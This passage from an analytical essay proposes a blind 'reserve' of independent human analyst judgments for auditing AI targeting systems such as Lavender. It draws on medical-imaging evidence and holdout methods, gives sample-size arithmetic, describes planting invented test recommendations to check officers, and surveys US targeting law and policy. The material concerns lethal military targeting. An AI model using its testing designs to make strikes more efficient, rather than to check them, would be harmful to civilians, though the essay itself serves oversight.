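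The study drew several letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this shift becomes unsafe only if a hospital lets their unaided skill disappear. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis and that the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

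Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no decline in the main follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

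| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, however, the uncertainty range includes a drop from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure is also weaker because it relies on the doctors' own estimates of size rather than the laboratory results that show which growths were adenomas.

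Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Reduced attention might be a habit that lasts only while AI is in regular use. The Polish arrangement is the closer comparison for military use, since an army would probably ask analysts to judge a few cases unaided while still using the system for the rest.

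Other research is more reassuring. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though doctors might have improved anyway in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who had not. By October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

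A loss of skill is possible but unproven. If it happened in targeting, automation would reduce the quality of independent decisions as well as their number. Engineers might then blame the system for disagreeing more often with unaided analysts, when the analysts had become worse.

### Where the comparison with targeting holds

Radiologists and moderators can lose part of their role and the whole process can still be checked against the facts, because other people and institutions keep supplying corrections. The table compares those corrections with what is publicly known about recommending people as targets.

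| | Breast screening | Content moderation | Targeting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later ground truth | Biopsies and interval cancers | Usually another person's reading of the rules | Documents or testimony, in some cases |
| Appeals | More tests before any treatment | Users can contest decisions | None before a strike |
| Stable definitions | Mostly | Vary by platform and country | Can change within days |
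| Outside regulator | Health authorities and ethics boards | European Commission, auditors and dispute bodies | None known to have routine access |

The biggest difference between medical imaging and targeting is that imaging decisions can later be checked against what happened to the patient. The MASAI trial could show that fewer readings did no harm because missed cancers eventually appeared in a registry. Targeting has no equivalent registry, so an army could cut its independent reviews by 92 percent, as MASAI cut second readings, and have no comparable way to find out whether accuracy had suffered.

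Object recognition is an exception, because analysts can correct a vision model's labels using later images, ground reports or captured equipment. The mammography results are a reasonable argument that software can take over this repetitive work from humans, provided the labels come from a better source than earlier approvals.

A system can safely make more mistakes when appeals or other later checks can correct them, so its precision can't be judged without knowing what happens to the people it gets wrong. In MASAI's AI group, only 338 of the 1,110 women whom radiologists called back had cancer, a precision of 30 percent. That was acceptable because further tests cleared the other 772 before anyone treated them for cancer. Lavender's reported precision was much higher, at 90 percent, but according to Abraham's sources, the only later check on a junior suspect's identity was whether he was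 male.

Relatives can protest after a strike, and journalists or monitoring groups may establish who died. These complaints and investigations could supply labels, as successful appeals do for platforms, but they come too late for the victim and depend on access to the site and the survivors. They also correct only false positives, because a legitimate target whom the army missed has no reason to report the error.

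Labels also stay valid longer in medical imaging than in content moderation. A biopsy result from 2015 is still usable today, apart from some borderline growths. Moderators apply rules that companies and governments can rewrite, and the same post may be legal in one EU country and illegal in another. Targeting is closer to moderation in this respect, so human targeting decisions also lose their value as labels faster than medical results do. Targeting has the added difficulty that the rules of engagement may be secret.

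Much of this evidence exists because of regulation. TikTok's staff numbers are public because EU law requires them, and MASAI's researchers registered their main outcome before they knew the results. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and armies have good reasons to keep targeting data from their enemies. But an inspector with a security clearance could still count reviews or check a sample of decisions without making the data public. Outside review does not guarantee quality, as the poor audit results for platforms' complaint systems show.

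MASAI used software to decide which scans needed the most human attention. Those with the highest scores went to two radiologists and could go on to a consensus meeting. In the reported use of Lavender on junior suspects, a score above the threshold led to less scrutiny, because officers treated it as a reason to skip the intelligence file. An army could apply MASAI's approach directly by giving the system's recommendations the most careful human review. This would reduce wrong strikes, but it would not reveal the people the system had missed.

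## Keeping a reserve of independent human decisions

An army could keep a reserve of cases that analysts judge without seeing the targeting system's output and that engineers don't use for training. It would test each version of the system on these cases, since it has nothing like a cancer registry to show what the system missed. Most recommendations would still go through the usual process without waiting for the test result.

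### How the reserve would work

1. Every three months, a team outside the unit that builds the system draws people at random from above and below the threshold, in roughly equal numbers. It records each person's chance of being drawn.
2. Software copies each file as it stood when the system scored the person, leaving out the score, the features behind it and any approval or strike report.
3. Trained analysts who don't normally handle the system's recommendations read the messages, images and informants' reports. They decide whether the person belongs to the armed group under a written, dated definition.
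4. They record their reasons and doubts, and may answer "cannot tell".
5. A second analyst repeats one case in five without seeing the first answer.
6. The team stores the answers where engineers can't read them, and keeps everyone in the reserve out of the training data.
7. Engineers hand over each new version, and the team scores it on the stored cases.

The analyst would therefore receive similar-looking files for the mechanic, who scored 83, and a baker who scored 41. The copy has to stop at the date of scoring, because a later report that the air force had bombed the mechanic's workshop would reveal that the system had recommended him.

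"Cannot tell" answers need their own line in the results, because a single precision figure would hide the uncertainty they create. If analysts judge that 270 of 316 recommended people are members, reject 26 and can't decide about 20, precision is between 85 and 92 percent.

The team has to be careful to keep reserve cases out of training. If an officer approves the mechanic in the normal queue and engineers add that approval to the training set, the next model will have been trained on the answer to one of its own test cases. The team also has to limit how many versions engineers test on the reserve. If they test 20 and keep the one with the best result, some of that result will be luck.

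An analyst who finds that a man recommended as a target is a civilian should report it at once, since the man may still be alive. An army could go further and hold every strike on a sampled person until the review is complete, which would delay only a few hundred strikes.

### How many cases it takes

The size of the reserve depends on how small a change the army wants to notice. Suppose precision was 90 percent and may have fallen to 85. The army accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there was none, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of recommended people that analysts have to judge is:

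*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 316

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square roots measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance at each level of precision. The team would report a fall if analysts confirmed 273 or fewer of the 316.

| Fall in precision | Cases needed | Analyst-hours at four hours each |
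|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 344 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 1,264 |
| 90% to 88% | About 1,850 | About 7,400 |

The test in the middle row would take the unit of 100 analysts in the earlier example about a third of a week. This assumes four hours a case, which is plausible only if the file is already assembled. The earlier example allowed 40 hours to work up a target from raw evidence, and at that rate the same test would occupy the whole unit for more than three weeks.

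The calculation also treats the old 90 percent as exact. If that figure came from an earlier sample, the army would need about 686 cases in each sample to detect the same fall.

A fuller reserve might contain 316 recommended people, 316 people below the threshold and 126 second readings. These 758 reviews would take about 3,030 hours. Building such a reserve every three months would take nearly 6 percent of the unit's time.

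A new version of the software can score the stored files in minutes, but it may recommend people whom the old version ranked very low, and the reserve will contain few of them. The team would have to draw more cases from that group before reporting a precision figure.

### Why finding misses costs more

If 1 percent of a population belongs to the armed group, a random sample of 316 people would include about three members. If the system had recommended two of those three, its estimated recall would be 67 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 99 percent.

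To estimate a recall of about 60 percent to within ten percentage points, analysts would need to find about 92 members, which means examining about 9,200 randomly selected people. At four hours each, this would take the whole unit 36,800 hours, or more than nine weeks.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps a good deal. In the invented town of 10,000, 250 people scored between 60 and 80, and 60 of them were members. Analysts who examined 100 of these 250 would find about 24 members, enough to estimate reasonably well how many members the system had narrowly missed.

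The other 9,600 people scored below 60, and only 20 of them were members. If analysts spent their remaining 216 reviews on this group, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding no members. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as 130 members in the group. If they found one, that person would count as 44 members in the estimate.

The reserve would therefore reveal little about members who don't resemble the known ones, such as messengers who never carry phones. Captured membership lists, prisoners and informants are better sources of information about them, although the members an army identifies this way are not a random sample either.

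Besides taking analysts' time, reviews below the threshold require them to read the private messages of hundreds of people whom nobody suspects. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) counts this kind of surveillance among the harms that military AI does to civilians. An army that scores a whole population already holds much of the data, but a person reading it is a further intrusion.

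### Hold-out sets in medicine

Medicine has a stricter version of the reserve. Liley and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that a risk score can spoil the data used to train its successor, briefly suggested not scoring some patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, developed this into a full method. In each period, doctors treat a random group of patients without a score, and engineers train the next score on that group alone.

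Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors give aspirin to women with high risk scores and fewer of them fall ill, so their records can skew the next score in the same way as successful alerts at the Toronto hospital.

The held-out women lose the benefit of the score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. With *N* patients in all and *n* of them held out, the total cost is:

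*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on *n* people. Holding out more patients raises the first part but makes the next score more accurate, which reduces *k*₂. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best holdout size was about 10,300, or 2.6 percent, and a second method gave 13,300. They had no access to the original patient records, so they based part of the estimate on artificial data.

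They also proved that, under their assumptions, the alternatives do worse in the long run. With well-chosen hold-out sets, excess costs can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3). If engineers never update the score, or update it on patients whom it has already influenced, costs grow at least in proportion to *N*. Their ethical argument rests on this result, because without a hold-out set every patient eventually gets a worse score.

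Targeting people for membership doesn't require a real hold-out group, because recommending the mechanic doesn't change whether he is a fighter, whereas aspirin changes whether a woman falls ill. Hiding the score from the reserve's analysts is enough, and everyone else can go on using it. A tool that predicts attacks, like the one Israel's domestic security agency used, would need a real hold-out group, so agents would have to leave some of its suspects alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

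Two of their warnings apply to the reserve. Doctors may learn how a score behaves and start applying its logic to patients who have no score. An analyst who has used a targeting system for months could likewise guess that it would flag a man with four handsets. They propose giving the held-out patients to separate doctors, which is why the third step uses separate analysts.

They also warn against treating patients who were scored but not treated as a ready-made hold-out set. Recommendations that officers rejected can't replace the reserve for much the same reason, since both the system and the officers influenced which cases are in that group.

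Unlike the medical hold-out set, which provides training data for the next model, the reserve is only for testing it. An army could use each case for both purposes. After using a case in several tests, the team could release it to the engineers as a dated label for training and draw a new case to replace it.

### Making a few human labels go further

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, combines a small number of human labels with a large number of machine ones. A machine labels every case, and the human answers correct its average:

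estimate = machine's average over all cases + average of (human answer − machine answer) over the sample

Suppose a list contains 10,000 recommended people, and a language model classifies 93 percent of them as members based on their files. Analysts judge a random sample of 300 files without seeing the model's answers. They identify 264 members, or 88 percent, while the model identified 279 in the same sample, or 93 percent. Subtracting this five-point difference from the model's figure for the whole list gives an estimate of 88 percent.

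The 300 human answers alone would have given the same estimate, but with more uncertainty. If the model wrongly accepted 18 people and wrongly rejected three, by the analysts' judgment, adding its answers lowers the standard error from 1.9 percentage points to about 1.5. Analysts working without the model would have to judge roughly 460 cases to reach the same standard error.

The targeting system's own recommendation is useless as the machine label in this calculation, because it is the same for everyone on the list. The system's scores might help if people with higher scores were more often members. The human sample corrects for the machine's mistakes, so they don't bias the result, but nothing corrects for mistakes by the analysts.

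### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports use another technique to test their X-ray screeners. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. If she misses it, the software records the miss. Real bombs are so rare that without these tests, screeners would have almost no practice at spotting them, and their supervisors would not know how many they would miss.

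An officer who approves recommendations has a similar problem if nine out of ten are correct. An army could plant some false recommendations in his queue, for example a rescue worker with a score of 91 or a school that the database still lists as a barracks. The share of planted recommendations he approved would estimate how often he approves wrong ones. Engineers need that rate to decide how much weight to give his approvals as labels.

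This takes very few cases. Of 20 planted files, the careful reviewer described earlier would approve about four and the hurried reviewer about 18.

Planting a false recommendation is more dangerous than planting a gun to test a screener, because the recommendation could kill someone if it escaped into the target bank. Military databases can be poorly connected, as when a correction never reached the main database before the Minab strike. The planted files should therefore describe invented people at addresses that don't exist, and the software should delete each file as soon as the officer has answered. But invented files may look artificial, and officers who recognise them will treat them more carefully than real ones.

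The technique shows whether officers read what is in the file. It can't show whether the intelligence in real files is true, so it would only supplement the reserve.

### Objections

Commanders may object that they have no time for this during a war, but by the earlier estimate of their working hours, the 300 soldiers in the Israeli target operation would have needed about half a day for a test of 316 cases. Abraham's sources say intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand two weeks into the war, although that check had serious flaws. Analysts far from the front could also do the work, since they would need only the files.

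The reply is weaker when conditions change faster than analysts can review cases. If an officer lowers the threshold for one afternoon, the review results will arrive after the strikes. The army could allow only thresholds that the reserve had already tested. That rule would at least prevent officers from using a setting whose error rate nobody knew, but it would not help if fighters had all changed phones the previous week.

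A more serious objection is that the analysts don't know the truth either. Suppose they confirm 95 percent of real members and wrongly confirm 30 percent of non-members. A fall in true precision from 90 to 85 percent would then appear as a fall from 88.5 to about 85.3 percent. The reserve could still detect this decline if the analysts' error rates stayed the same, but it would need about 810 cases instead of 316.

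Errors that come from shared doctrine are harder to find, because a second analyst who uses the same loose definition of "operative" will agree with the first. Analysts from another service or an allied country might question the definition, and captured documents can settle some individual cases. There is no good way to check whether a dead man was an operative if he appears on no list and left no papers. The reserve would measure only whether the system agrees with careful analysts, and the army should report the result in those words.

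Skill may also fade if analysts rarely judge cases from raw evidence. Medical research on this is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but the reserve would give analysts practice. If eight analysts shared 316 cases, each would judge about 40, or roughly a month's work every quarter. If 100 analysts shared them, each would judge about three, which is probably too few to maintain their skills. A small permanent team would keep its skills better, though its knowledge of how fighters behave might become outdated unless its members sometimes returned to ordinary intelligence work.

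Finally, people may be worse at the task than the machine. In early tests of Maven described by Just Security, human analysts correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while the system did so 60 percent of the time and only 30 percent in snow. Those figures don't show how well current models perform, and the machine could well be better than people now.

If the machine is more accurate than the analysts, scoring it against their answers will make it look worse than it is. For example, if the machine is right about 95 percent of the reserve cases and the analysts about 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 86 percent. A third team should therefore investigate the disagreements. A reserve of 316 cases would have about 44, which would take 880 hours at 20 hours each. The team should find the machine right in about 30 and the analysts right in about 14,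 which would be good evidence for trusting the machine more. It would miss the one or two cases where both were wrong unless it also investigated some of the agreements.

### What law and policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the treaty, but the duty is also widely accepted as customary law, which binds states regardless.

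Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that when commanders rely on AI to find targets, their duty extends to the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. The argument builds on commanders' existing duty to judge the reliability of information from intelligence services. A report for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign also said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

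On that reading, a reserve is one way to meet the duty, and an army with hundreds of analysts would have difficulty arguing that 1,264 hours is infeasible. But this is one scholar's interpretation, and Article 57 doesn't mention samples or blind review. Even after a good test result, someone would still have to check the next target. Andersin (2025) concludes in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that commanders need enough time to verify the targets an algorithm generates.

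The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed services to monitor fielded weapons and identify when a change in the design or the operating environment calls for new tests. For targeting software, this would mean testing again after retraining, or after a population changed its phones. However, this requirement is meant to prevent unintended engagements, and it doesn't specify whose judgment should count as the right answer.

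The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover software that just recommends targets to people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that extending it to such software would be a "big change".

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could require a reserve, but the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not find out whether they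 do. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an official who wants to deploy quickly could treat a quarterly blind review as one.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the old directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive leaves guidance on testing AI in weapons to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

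The House version of Congress's 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about the use of force, including those used to develop targets. The new rules would have to cover testing, audits and training. The Senate version would require tests of targeting AI in realistic conditions and training for operators in how to question its output.

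The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the Senate's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" already appears in the 2023 directive. Just Security compared the bills in July and found that they do not specify how much "time, information, and independence" an operator needs.

Both versions would also set up a record of AI failures. It would be useful but would contain only the failures somebody had noticed, and the reserve is meant to find the others.

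The proposal nearest to requiring independent human decisions was a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin. It would have banned autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the defence secretary waive the ban if a system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. To justify a waiver, the Pentagon would have had to measure human error on the same task, a figure missing from the public accounts of Lavender. The Senate's defence bill adopted the ban without the waiver, which made the ban stronger but also seems to have removed the requirement to measure human error.

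Another 2026 bill, by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. The study could show whether analysts are losing the ability to judge cases without AI, but it would not itself give them cases to practise on.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right and evaluating it systematically after missions. Its definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that needs an officer's approval for every strike could therefore fall outside the definition, even if the officer approved everything within seconds.

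Allied policies are less specific. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An army could meet either description without keeping a reserve of independent human decisions.

No military is publicly known to keep a reserve of independent human decisions. Unit 8200's check of Lavender comes closest, but there is no report that anyone repeated it. The labels bought by the American geospatial agency cover only objects in images. A military may have a secret reserve, but it could publish the reserve's size, the date of the last test and the result without identifying any targets.
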